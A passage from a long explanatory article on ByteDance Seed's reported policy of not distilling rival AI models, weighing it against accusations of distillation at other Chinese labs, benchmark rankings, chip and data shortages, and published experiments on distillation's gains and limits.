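| ByteDance | Refuses, reportedly even when the rival's model is open-weight | Closed | No |
| Alibaba | Says it does not use outputs of proprietary models | Many open-weight | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Denies copying OpenAI's reasoning examples for R1 | Open-weight | Yes |
| Moonshot | No official reply by 17 August | Open-weight since July 2025 | Yes |
| MiniMax | No official reply by 17 August | Open-weight | Yes |

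The advisory also named StepFun and Z.ai, but not Tencent, Baidu or Xiaomi. A company that nobody has accused has less reason to publish a policy, so silence from Tencent would mean less than silence from Moonshot. The refusal to distill may be unique to ByteDance, as the summary at the head of 胡说成理's article says, but another developer could have a similar rule that has not leaked. Outsiders know about Seed's rule only because employees talked to reporters and Zhu later gave a speech.

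### How DeepSeek and Moonshot distill their own models

DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 each had a late post-training stage in which the developer distilled several of its own models into one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this stage more fully.

After pre-training, DeepSeek trained specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each first on examples and then through reinforcement learning on tasks from its own area. It also trained specialists to reason at different lengths by varying the penalty for long answers. DeepSeek then needed to combine the abilities of these specialists, more than ten teachers in all, in a single model.

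For its previous model, V3.2, DeepSeek had relied on reinforcement learning with different kinds of tasks mixed together. In V4 it replaced that stage with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teachers supply probabilities for each next token. For one position in the student's answer, the loss is:

$$L = \sum_{k} w_k\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p^{(k)}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p^{(k)}\big) = \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p^{(k)}(y)}$$

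Here $q(y)$ is the probability the student gives to token $y$, $p^{(k)}(y)$ is the probability that teacher $k$ gives it, and $w_k$ is that teacher's weight. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when the student and teacher give every token the same probability. Because each term is multiplied by $q(y)$, the penalty is largest for tokens that the student rates as likely and the teacher rates as unlikely. The student is meant to learn mathematics from the mathematics specialist and programming from the coding specialist.

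Training on the student's own text helps with mistakes that the teachers would not make. If the student takes a wrong step in a proof, the teacher's finished proofs may never show how to continue from that step, but with this method the teacher supplies probabilities for that position.

DeepSeek also avoided the common shortcut of looking only at the token the student wrote. In the earlier soup example, with teacher probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a student at one third for each word, the shortcut scores the student's word by $\log(p/q)$, which gives +0.74 for "hot", −0.51 for "salty" and −1.20 for "thin". The average is −0.32, but the individual scores vary widely around it. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this noise often makes training unstable, so DeepSeek compared the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary.

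V4's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so storing a probability for each token at every position for every teacher would take up too much space. DeepSeek instead stored the teacher's last internal state and recalculated the probabilities from it when needed. For a teacher the size of V4's larger version, that state is 7,168 numbers per position, about an eighteenth as many. A developer can do this only with a model whose parameters it has. The teacher and student must also share a vocabulary, which is easy to arrange when one company builds both.

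Moonshot used a similar design for K3. According to a newsletter, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, it trained nine teachers in-house, one for each combination of three areas (general tasks, coding, and "agentic" tasks that take many steps with tools) and three levels of reasoning effort. *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes by Diogenes / Oratis, gives the same sequence of training on examples, reinforcement learning for the nine teachers, and on-policy distillation into one model. Xiaomi had described this kind of merging in January, in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). On mathematics and coding tests, Xiaomi's merged model matched or beat the strongest teacher in most areas.

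All three companies own both the teachers and the student, so this is self-distillation, and Seed could do the same without breaking Zhang's rule.

Self-distillation does not show that a model is free of rivals' influence, however, because teacher models can pass on abilities they gained from rivals' outputs. If Moonshot used Fable's output in example training and reinforcement learning, as the advisory alleges, some of Fable's ability could have reached K3 through Moonshot's own teachers. The same would apply to Seed if a rival's text got into one of its teachers' training data.

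### Distillation as a normal method

On 24 July, two days after the White House accused Moonshot, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the open letter in his first post on X. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others had signed it. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* counts 25 signatory companies and says they argued for open models and urged Congress not to impose premature restrictions.

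The letter defended distillation as a technique that developers everywhere need to evaluate and improve models, and as the continuation of an open-source tradition dating back to the 1980s, according to Caixin Global. The signatories accepted that some extraction of outputs is unlawful, but wanted governments to deal with it through specific legal and commercial rules.

Nvidia and Meta have commercial reasons for this view. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train and run open models. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August and highlighted its use of distillation throughout training.

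In 2023, researchers at Berkeley trained a model called Vicuna on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and Microsoft trained its 13-billion-parameter Orca on GPT-4's reasoning. 胡说成理 points out that people celebrated such projects at the time and called nobody an attacker, although the projects used the same technique that American companies now complain about. According to the article, today's distillation differs in its scale, the methods of getting access and who is doing it.

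Those differences matter to Anthropic, which also accepts distillation. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted the company calling it a "widely used and legitimate training method". Anthropic objects to networks of fake accounts and to the copying of a closed model against its owner's terms. The letter's signatories and Anthropic therefore disagree less about distillation than about how strongly the government should respond to its misuse.

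American developers also distill Chinese models. Thinking Machines, a US start-up, openly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, which came out on 15 July, Fortune reported. Seed's researchers proposed a very similar approach as a compromise that month, but Zhang reportedly refused it.

Zhang's refusal is consistent with the letter, because its signatories were arguing about what governments should permit and he was deciding what would make Seed better at research. Even the claim that distillation is essential conflicts with Seed's rule only if it refers to distilling rivals' models.

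### Open and closed models

ByteDance is the only major Chinese AI company whose language models are almost all proprietary, according to 杨's summary of The Information's report, while its competitors focus on open models. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their flagship models, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) counts MiniMax's M3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 among the leading open-weight models.

Moonshot began as a closed developer and started publishing its flagship models' weights only with Kimi K2 in July 2025. Colville's *Moonshot, Revisited* describes a meeting with three Moonshot researchers in April 2026. One said that if the company did not release its models for free, "no-one knows who we are". They also said the marketing team was more interested in closed models because of the revenue. Colville warns that the company was trying to impress a group of Western writers, though admitting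 to a disagreement with the marketing team is not an obvious way to do that.

ByteDance has less need for that kind of publicity. Doubao had 419 million monthly users in September, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile cited by 钛媒体. ByteDance can offer them a new model without releasing its weights, which competitors could use to distill it. Competitors could still collect the model's answers through ByteDance's API, but not the full set of probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens.

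"Open-weight" models also differ in when their weights come out and how they are licensed. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, announced the release of the full weights, but Moonshot published them only in late July, after people had used the model through its own service for more than a week. Seed's supporters of distillation could not have run K3 on ByteDance's servers before then. Diogenes / Oratis add that the weights carry a more restrictive licence than the software released with them, so ByteDance's lawyers would have had terms to check even for an open model.

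Chinese developers learn from each other in ways that Seed's rule, as reported, does not prohibit. Moonshot's K3 uses a method of compressing attention from DeepSeek-V2 and builds on DeepSeek-V3's way of distributing work within the model, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot got these ideas from published research, without needing answers from DeepSeek's models, and Seed's engineers could do the same. Seed has also published papers on its training systems and released VeRL, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning.

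The main exception to ByteDance's closed approach is Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight base model released in August 2025. Seed ran the complete pre-training on Chinese chips, according to 钛媒体's account of Zhu's speech. Among competitors' flagships, Moonshot's K3 has about 77 times as many parameters and the larger version of DeepSeek V4 has about 44 times as many. Seed-OSS gave outside researchers a useful model to study, but ByteDance gave away much less by releasing it than Moonshot did with K3.

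### Rivals' models in ByteDance's office product

ByteDance does offer rivals' models to its customers. At the end of August it launched Doubao Work, a platform of AI agents for companies, and between late October and November it added models from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. 钛媒体 explains this as an attempt to keep business customers who might otherwise choose competing products from Tencent and Alibaba.

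Letting customers use Kimi through Doubao Work does not break Zhang's rule, because Kimi's answers go to the customer and are not used to train a ByteDance model unless ByteDance saves them for that purpose. Moonshot's researchers similarly use a rival's product. They told Colville that they now write much of their code with Anthropic's Claude Code.

The arrangement could still make the rule harder to enforce. ByteDance said in November that Doubao Work had more than 8 million daily users. If, hypothetically, 1% of them each sent ten requests a day to rivals' models, ByteDance would receive 800,000 answers daily, more than the roughly 640,000 exchanges a day that Anthropic alleged in Alibaba's case. There is no evidence that ByteDance trains on any of these answers. But checks for unusual API traffic would not help much, because the product is meant to generate heavy use of rivals' models.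 ByteDance would have to control who can read the stored answers and keep them out of Seed's training data.

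## What model rankings and release dates show about the cost

Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai already had stronger language models than Seed when Zhang told the team in July that it could accept being behind for a while. ByteDance's next version, planned for August, had still not come out in early December. Refusing to distill probably accounts for some of that gap, but Seed was also short of chips and data, and several of its teams were duplicating each other's work.

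### Where Seed stood in summer 2026

ByteDance released Seed 2.1, a model for office work and coding, on 23 June. According to *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* (杨, 2026), the company reported that the larger version, Seed 2.1 Pro, had the highest score on GDPval, a test built from realistic professional tasks. IT之家 later noted that the team had acknowledged the model needed to improve on the hardest open-ended tasks and on research problems.

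Seed did worse in independent rankings. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and knowledge into an Intelligence Index. On 7 August 高允毅 reported that Seed 2.1 Pro was 21st on the index, with Kimi K3 second, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max fourth and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 seventh. 钛媒体 repeated the figure a week later. But according to one summary of The Information's story, Seed's model was missing from Artificial Analysis.

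A copy of the index from 12 August fits the second account better. *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, a page on llmbase.ai that takes its scores from Artificial Analysis, listed the top 100 of 596 entries, and none was ByteDance's. If Seed 2.1 Pro had been the 21st-best model, it would have scored about 48 and appeared well inside that list.

| Model | Rank given by 高允毅 | Rank on the llmbase.ai copy | Rank if each company counts once | Score |
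|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 | 9 | 4 | 58.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 7 | 23 | 7 | 52.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8 | 27 | 9 | 51.8 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 21 | Not in the top 100 | 20 or lower | Not shown |

The copy lists a model several times if it can run at several levels of reasoning effort, which pushes most ranks down. Counting each company once, by its best model, gives ranks very close to 高允毅's. ByteDance was not among the nineteen companies with a model in the top 100, so it could be 20th at best. A second copy, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, includes ByteDance's older Doubao Seed Code, with 34 points.

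The 21st place may therefore be ByteDance's rank among companies, based on an older model, and Artificial Analysis may never have scored Seed 2.1 Pro. This is inferred from two copies of the index, but it would explain why one report gave the model a rank and another found no entry for it. In any case, the figure is poor evidence of how good Seed 2.1 Pro was.

Coding rankings give a better comparison. In July, K3 topped a coding leaderboard from the organisation Arena, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, according to The Information. Press reports in August put Seed 2.1 Pro 16th on the web-development list of Arena's Code Arena, where people vote on the pages that models build.

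Seed had looked much stronger a few months earlier. In February, Seed 2.0 ranked ninth on Chatbot Arena and was the only Chinese model in the top ten, according to the National Business Daily report *张一鸣内部会直言数据是核心瓶颈 字节AI长跑没有捷径* (李宇彤, 2026). Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, which measure something different from scores on difficult tests, so the two positions do not show how far Seed fell.

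### The delay of Doubao 2.2

ByteDance had planned to release its next model, Doubao 2.2, in August, but at the end of that month 钛媒体's *独家｜字节豆包2.2推迟发布，Coding疯狂补课* reported a delay. People close to the company said ByteDance wanted to do more pre-training and post-training to improve the model's coding, tool use and work as an agent. They described 2.2 as a stopgap between two generations, because Seed could not wait until its much larger next-generation model to fix its coding. Both that report and IT之家's *消息称字节跳动豆包大模型2.2将推迟发布，原计划8月推出* (2026) say that one of Seed's main goals was to make an impact in coding comparable to that of GLM-5.2 and K3 by the end of 2026.

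ByteDance upgraded Seed 2.1 Pro in September, but on 7 December 钛媒体 reported that version 2.2 was more than three months late, with no sign of a release. In the meantime, Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro, MiniMax had released M4, and Z.ai had released GLM-5.4.

The delay is the most visible sign of the policy's possible downside. According to 钛媒体, Seed still had to work out which coding tasks were worth training on, and how to generate and check long records of an agent at work, design rewards and teach a model to correct its own mistakes. A rival's outputs would have supplied many of those records. They would have helped less with rewards, which depend on Seed's own training system.

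But Seed was already refusing to distill when it released 2.0 in February and 2.1 in June, so the policy alone does not explain why 2.2 was late. ByteDance held 2.2 back because management wanted a bigger improvement than usual after K3 and GLM-5.2 had raised expectations.

Rankings from the autumn do not show where Seed stands now. On 31 October, *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)* included scores for 89 models, none of them from ByteDance. Tencent had none either, so a missing score does not mean that a company's models perform badly. The best Chinese entry, K3.1 Pro, was 22nd. Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 were 38th to 40th.

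The October scores also can't be compared with August's. K3 at its low setting dropped from 48.3 to 17.4 although Moonshot had not released a worse model, so Artificial Analysis had evidently made its index harder. Willison reported that Artificial Analysis had scored K3.1 Pro at 55 on release, two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. On the 31 October copy, K3.1 Pro had 46 and GPT-6 Astra 56.9. If a change of tests can move a model from two points ahead of a rival to about 11 behind, a single rank is only a rough guide to quality.

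On 19 November, 钛媒体 described Seed as clearly behind Moonshot and Z.ai in coding and agents. In the December speech, ByteDance's Zhu said that the company was not at the front and trailed the leading American laboratories by a fairly large gap.

### How long ByteDance expects to need

Liang admitted in August that the gap had widened, and Zhang forecast in November that ByteDance would need until at least 2029 or 2030 to catch up. Neither said how large the gap was. Zhang also said the company was capable of competing with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Paper.

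The August commentary in 钛媒体 quotes an estimate that ByteDance's language models were half a year behind, without saying whose it was. Half a year sounds much shorter than Zhang's three or four, but the two figures are compatible, because the leaders keep improving. Suppose Seed is $g$ months behind and makes $r$ months' worth of progress for every month of the leaders' progress. It catches up after this many months:

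$$t = \frac{g}{r-1}$$

To close a six-month gap at some point between January 2029 and December 2030, Seed would have to improve 12% to 23% faster than the leading American companies until then. That is ambitious because Seed has worse chips.

The same formula can express the disagreement inside Seed. Supporters of distillation wanted to reduce $g$ quickly. Zhu argued that distilled data hides the feedback a team needs, which amounts to claiming that distillation would also lower $r$. Suppose distillation cut the gap from six months to three but reduced Seed's speed advantage from 20% to 10%. Seed would need 30 months to close the gap either way, though with distillation it would have better products to sell in the meantime. Nobody outside ByteDance knows the real values, and ByteDance may not know them either.

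### How much of the gap comes from refusing to distill

Employees and researchers name the refusal to distill as one cause of the lag, and they also describe a lost head start. A model that is weaker at launch is used less, so its developers get less data about where it fails, which makes it harder to improve the next version.

This argument needs qualifying for ByteDance, which has more users than any other Chinese chatbot company. By June, its Doubao models were processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day, according to 李宇彤. But Seed is short of data from particular kinds of use. Guo Tao, an investor and AI specialist whom 李宇彤 interviewed, said that ByteDance's consumer and office products produced plenty of data, but mostly from shallow tasks with little rigorous reasoning or specialist knowledge. Programmers who work with Claude or Kimi all day produce a different kind of data. ByteDance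 has its own coding tool, Trae, but 钛媒体 notes that developers never came to regard the company's coding models as the best.

Seed's ranking in February suggests that refusing to distill does not fully explain why it fell behind. ByteDance had already refused at least once by then, and Seed 2.0 was still the highest-ranked Chinese model on Chatbot Arena. It lost that lead because competitors released much better models over the next five months, which they may have done partly by distilling. The September advisory's allegations about K3 and Z.ai concern American models released after February.

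A comparison between Chinese companies gives a similar result. In the August copy of the index, five of the six companies that the advisory later named had a model that scored higher than any from Xiaomi or Tencent, which it did not name. Distillation may have caused this, or American companies may have watched their strongest competitors most closely. The pattern had weakened by 31 October, when Xiaomi scored slightly higher than MiniMax and StepFun, two of the named companies.

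Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information in July that K3 challenged the perception that Chinese open-source models advance simply by learning from the best American ones. If he is right, much of the gap between Seed and K3 has causes other than distillation.

### Data and chips

Zhang named data as Seed's most pressing problem. Zhu's estimate implies that Seed's pre-training dataset is several times smaller than the leading American ones, while Bloomberg reported that it is orders of magnitude smaller. ByteDance said in 2025 that it had trained Seed-OSS-36B, a small open model, on 12 trillion tokens, about one-seventeenth of Zhu's figure of nearly 200 trillion. Seed's main models have probably used more data than that, so the smaller gap is more plausible.

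Refusing to distill closed models cannot explain a pre-training gap of this size, because nobody could collect that much text through a rival's API. If a company collected answers at the rate Anthropic alleged for Alibaba, and each answer had 5,000 tokens, it would gather about 3.2 billion tokens a day and need 86 years to reach 100 trillion.

Seed could run an open-weight model such as K3 on its own servers and have it write as much as the hardware allowed. It can do the same with its own models, but the text would be worse wherever K3 is better. ByteDance has the capacity in principle, since the 1,000 trillion tokens that Zhu thought Seed might have to generate are less than six days of Doubao's traffic. But most of that capacity serves customers, and a model large enough to write good training data costs more to run than one that answers everyday questions.

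Outside experts disagree about whether data is the main limit. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, told 李宇彤 that ByteDance has plenty of data but lacks the computing power to turn it into model capability. Guo thought data was one bottleneck, along with model architecture, training methods and software efficiency.

ByteDance cannot buy Nvidia's best chips, and its alternatives have problems. Its own AI chip performed below expectations this year, and the head of the chip team has resigned, according to LatePost reporting that 钛媒体 cites. Huawei cannot make enough of its Ascend chips to meet Chinese demand, and moving software from Nvidia's system to Huawei's takes a lot of engineering.

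The shortages also exposed a weakness in Seed's organisation. ByteDance likes to have several teams work on the same problem and then back the most successful one. Seed had separate groups for text, code, vision and speech, each with its own data and post-training staff. By 2026 even ByteDance lacked the computing power to support so many parallel projects, according to a LatePost report relayed by 钛媒体. In August Seed merged the groups into four departments, covering pre-training data, reinforcement learning, post-training for office work, and post-training for chat. A company that distilled rival models would have faced the same chip shortage and duplicated work.

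### Seedance as a comparison

ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 became one of the leading video models under the same management and export controls, reportedly without distilling outside models. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* places it in the top two on both Arena's and Artificial Analysis's video leaderboards. By August, its sales were running at $2 billion a year, according to 钛媒体.

In late 2025 the team took a risk on the model's size. Some members thought 100 billion parameters was safer, but Zeng Yan, who led pre-training, argued for at least 200 billion, and Wu Yonghui backed that plan at Seed's formal review, according to 钛媒体. Seed's managers now hope to repeat the result in coding by concentrating talent and resources in the same way.

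Seedance shows that ByteDance can build a leading model without a rival's outputs. It is less helpful for judging how much the refusal holds back its language models, partly because video data is more plentiful. People post more than 80 million short videos a day on Douyin, by 高允毅's figure, but they produce little expert reasoning or well-tested code. Weaker chips also hurt Seedance less because it is small by the standards of language models. K3 has about 14 times as many parameters as Zeng's minimum.

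Seed's video team also had less to gain from distillation because it was near the front of its field and had few better models to learn from, while the language team could choose among a dozen. Competition in video was weaker too, partly because OpenAI closed its video product, Sora.

ByteDance is trying to apply some of the video team's methods to text. In November a group led by Zeng released Cola2, an experimental language model that first works out the content of a passage in compressed form, as video models do with pictures, and then writes the words. 钛媒体 reports that Cola2 beat Llama-3-8B, an older Meta model trained on 43 times as much text, on two standard tests. Such methods would ease the shortage of data if they worked at full scale. But the group says Cola2 is far from fully trained, and beating an old, small model on two tests is a modest result.

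### The 10-trillion-parameter model

ByteDance's main answer to its rivals is a much larger language model. In August the Financial Times reported on a model of up to 10 trillion parameters, which, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026), could be close in size to Anthropic's Mythos. Chinese accounts of the report differ about how far along the work was. 高允毅 wrote that ByteDance was still exploring the idea, while 钛媒体 said pre-training had begun and would take three to six months. In November 李宇彤 referred only to preliminary research on a model of more than 5 trillion parameters. ByteDance may have changed its plan, or this model may be a step toward the larger one.

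Zhu explained the reasoning in December. According to 邓 and 张, a larger model can learn from valuable examples that appear only rarely in the training data, but the extra size is wasted without much more good data. ByteDance is therefore building its own systems for producing data and buying more under licence. In August it also combined several data teams into a department called AI Data and Security, which ranks alongside Seed. Its previous head was reportedly about to leave.

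A rough calculation shows how much the chip shortage could slow the training of a model this size. Training takes about six operations per parameter in use per token. Large models use only some of their parameters at a time, so suppose this one uses 300 billion and trains on 50 trillion tokens. That comes to $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations. An H20 can perform about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40% of that. Training would take almost a year on 50,000 H20s, compared with a little over three weeks on the same number of Nvidia's B200s.

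ByteDance would need between 100,000 and 200,000 H20s, or the equivalent in other chips, to finish in three to six months. Larger clusters also break down more often. 高允毅 estimates that if a chip fails once in 100,000 hours on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have a failure every ten hours, and a cluster of 100,000 would have one every hour. The software has to recover each time without losing much work.

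Size doesn't guarantee a better model. Willison pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in August, one point less than a GLM model with 753 billion. If Seed's weakness is its data or methods, it could spend a lot of money on the larger model before discovering that.

钛媒体 put ByteDance's capital spending at over 150 billion yuan in 2025 and estimated in August that it would exceed 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) in 2026. The $70 billion Bloomberg reported for 2026 was the most management was considering, so actual spending may be much lower. In September ByteDance also arranged a $29.6 billion bank loan, mainly for data centres and chips, according to 李宇彤. ByteDance would need most of this money with or without distillation.

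### Doubao's users and the commercial cost

A year without a leading model could ruin a start-up, but ByteDance can withstand it more easily. Doubao's monthly users rose 143.6% in the year to September 2026, according to QuestMobile figures that 李宇彤 cites. Most of that growth came while Seed's models were losing ground to competitors. People who use a free assistant for everyday questions evidently do not choose it by its leaderboard rank.

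But those users bring in very little money. LatePost estimated that in May Doubao cost tens of millions of yuan a day to run and earned less than one million, according to 钛媒体. That month ByteDance introduced subscriptions at 68, 200 and 500 yuan, and quality matters more once people have to pay. Some users complained online that Doubao was stupid and now also cost money. One wrote that they could switch between Kimi and Z.ai's model, since some large company would always have a free one.

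Seed is weakest at coding and long tasks, which matters most to businesses because they buy models for that work. ByteDance may keep some of those customers by offering rivals' models such as Kimi in Doubao Work, but Seed learns little from requests sent to them.

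## What experiments show about the gains and limits of distillation

The Seed researchers who wanted to distill expected quick gains. Zhu agreed that they would get them, but objected that a team that distills fails to learn things it otherwise would. Published experiments bear on both points, though most used student models with at most 32 billion parameters, about 1% of Kimi K3's size.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning alone

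In the best-known comparison, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that had only been pre-trained. It trained one copy on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning. It trained the other without any R1 output, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Trained on R1's outputs | R1 itself |
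|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test than the one trained with reinforcement learning, closing between 43% and 78% of the gap between that model and R1. DeepSeek concluded that distillation gives small models excellent results, while reinforcement learning on the same models takes enormous computing power and may still not match them.

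The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, which DeepSeek had to do first. It also favours distillation because the students were small. Reinforcement learning without a teacher gave no meaningful improvement on AIME when DeepSeek tried it on early models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. But it raised the AIME score of DeepSeek-V3's 671-billion-parameter base model from 15.6% to 77.9%, producing R1-Zero after about 5.3 million attempts at problems (10,400 steps of 512 attempts each).

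A company that can train a base model of that size can therefore build reasoning ability without a rival's help. It would probably gain less from distillation than the 32-billion-parameter student did, unless the rival's model was far better than its own. DeepSeek thought that going beyond human intelligence might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, a view close to Zhang's.

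### When distilling saves computing power

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple studied distillation during pre-training in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, without the part of the 2015 loss that rewards predicting the correct next word. The formula the researchers fitted to these runs predicted a student's loss to within about 1%.

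The total computing cost is roughly:

$$C \approx 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T$$

$N_S$ and $N_T$ are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the numbers of tokens each trains on. The terms are the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher over the same text, and to train the teacher. Running a teacher three times the student's size takes as much compute as training the student.

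If a developer has to count all three uses of computing power toward a single student, ordinary training always produces a better model with the same total. Distillation is more efficient only when the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to a certain amount of training. Ordinary training catches up after that point, which comes later for larger students.

A company that distills a rival's model avoids the cost of training a teacher because the rival has already paid it. But a company also avoids that cost when it distills its own flagship into cheaper models, which Seed's rule allows. The rule does prevent Seed from using rivals' models as teachers when they are better than its own.

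Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation helps most when the student has a modest amount of text to train on. Even their longest runs used less than one-twentieth of the tokens that ByteDance used for the small Seed-OSS-36B, so this finding may not apply to Seed, despite its shortage of data. Their method also requires the teacher's full probabilities and a shared vocabulary, so it would not work on a closed model such as Claude.

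### The cost of making synthetic data

Zhu's estimate that 100 trillion usable synthetic tokens may require generating 1,000 trillion gives a rough idea of what a company saves by using a rival's outputs. A model with $N$ active parameters needs about $2N$ operations to generate a token and $6N$ to train on one. If the model that writes the data is the same size as the model that learns from it, then:

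$$\frac{\text{generation}}{\text{training}} = \frac{2N \times 1{,}000\ \text{trillion}}{6N \times 100\ \text{trillion}} \approx 3.3$$

Generating the data would take about 3.3 times as much computation as training on it. For a model with 300 billion active parameters, generation would take $6 \times 10^{26}$ operations. At the speed assumed earlier for ByteDance's planned large model, 100,000 H20 chips would need more than three years to generate the data.

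More generally, if a developer keeps a fraction $a$ of what the teacher writes, the ratio becomes:

$$\frac{\text{generation}}{\text{training}} = \frac{N_T}{3a\,N_S}$$

Zhu's figures imply that $a$ is 0.1, so generation takes 3.3 times as much compute as training. Suppose that a rival's open-weight model is the same size as the developer's own but writes better data, so that the developer can keep half of it. Generation would then take 0.67 times as much compute as training, and total compute would fall by about 62%. If the rival's model instead had three times as many active parameters and the developer still kept half the data, generation would take twice as much compute as training.

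These estimates ignore the extra computation that long texts require, and chips usually run less efficiently when generating than when training, so the real cost of generation would be higher. But a company can spread that cost by reusing a dataset for several models. 邓 and 张 also report that Zhu referred to 1,000 trillion tokens' worth of inference, which may include text that a model reads while checking other text. Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, but chips do it more efficiently.

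A count of operations also leaves out much of the work that distillation saves, because a rival's outputs already reflect its work on choosing problems, rejecting bad answers and designing rewards. A company that trains on those outputs still has to choose prompts, filter the answers and pay for access or hardware, but it avoids many failed experiments and so misses the experience that Zhu wanted the team to gain.

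A closed model's API is too slow for collecting 100 trillion tokens, which would cost $1.5 billion at $15 per million. A company that wanted this saving would probably run an open-weight model instead.

### Agents trained on stronger models' records

In coding and other long tasks, a teacher model supplies a record of everything it did, not just an answer. Students can learn a lot from a small number of these records. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model trained on 2,322 carefully filtered records from a frontier teacher beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at tasks on websites. Those two models date from 2024, so the student outperformed an earlier generation of models rather than its teacher.

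*Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) describes a much larger collection, with over 200,000 software engineering records from MiniMax-M2.5 and a Qwen3.5 model. The best result among the student models was 61.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, and 36.8% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The paper warns that the students probably inherit their teachers' systematic errors. Both teachers come from Chinese developers, so Seed could have tried this approach without using an American model.

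Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, tested whether the strongest agent is also the best teacher. They collected about 8,100 records of successful runs from each of four models on the same command-line tasks. They trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on each set and scored the resulting models on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student with 8 billion parameters | Student with 32 billion parameters |
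|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Students trained on Claude's outputs performed worst, although Claude was the best agent. The best students came from DeepSeek-V3.2, which was the worst agent. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how often each model inspected the relevant file or folder before acting. DeepSeek did so before 13.4% of its actions, compared with 2.5% for Claude, which tended to go straight to a solution. A weaker student can copy Claude's short sequence of commands but may not learn how to work out which commands to use.

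They tested this explanation by removing DeepSeek's turns with relevant inspections from the training data, which lowered the larger student's score from 20.6% to 17.2%. Removing the same number of turns at random lowered it only to 19.1%. The difference of about two points supports the explanation but is much smaller than the difference between the teachers.

To compare the four teachers fairly, the researchers also used only tasks that all of them had solved. This removed Claude's main advantage by excluding the harder tasks that only Claude could do, which a company distilling it would presumably want most. Still, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for written reasoning. Teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than the smaller QwQ-32B, and unfamiliar styles of reasoning seemed harder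 for a student to learn.

These results strengthen the case for the compromise that Zhang reportedly refused. If a weaker open-weight model can teach as well as Claude, or better, Seed would have lost little by not distilling closed models. The results also suggest that Seed's own models could be useful teachers even though they rank below the best.

Distillation may lose less of its value than Zhu forecasts as reasoning traces become harder to read, at least for large student models learning to act as agents. In another agent study, *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), students that learned from a frontier agent's actions alone consistently beat students that trained on its written reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar tasks, written reasoning mattered more to the smaller students.

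### Whether a student can pass its teacher

高允毅, who defends ByteDance's choice, writes that a company that distills can only approach the ability of the model it copies. Many results fit that pattern. DeepSeek's distilled model scored below its teacher, R1, on all four tests. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a closed frontier model rewrote a small web agent's failed attempts in the agent's own style, but the agent still reached only about half of the frontier model's success rate.

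A student can outperform its teacher, as Busbridge and colleagues saw with some students in pre-training. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), Lu and Liu at Princeton studied this more systematically. They trained 24 teachers, one for each combination of four model sizes and six amounts of text, and used each to help train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. Each student learned partly from the real text and partly from its teacher's probabilities.

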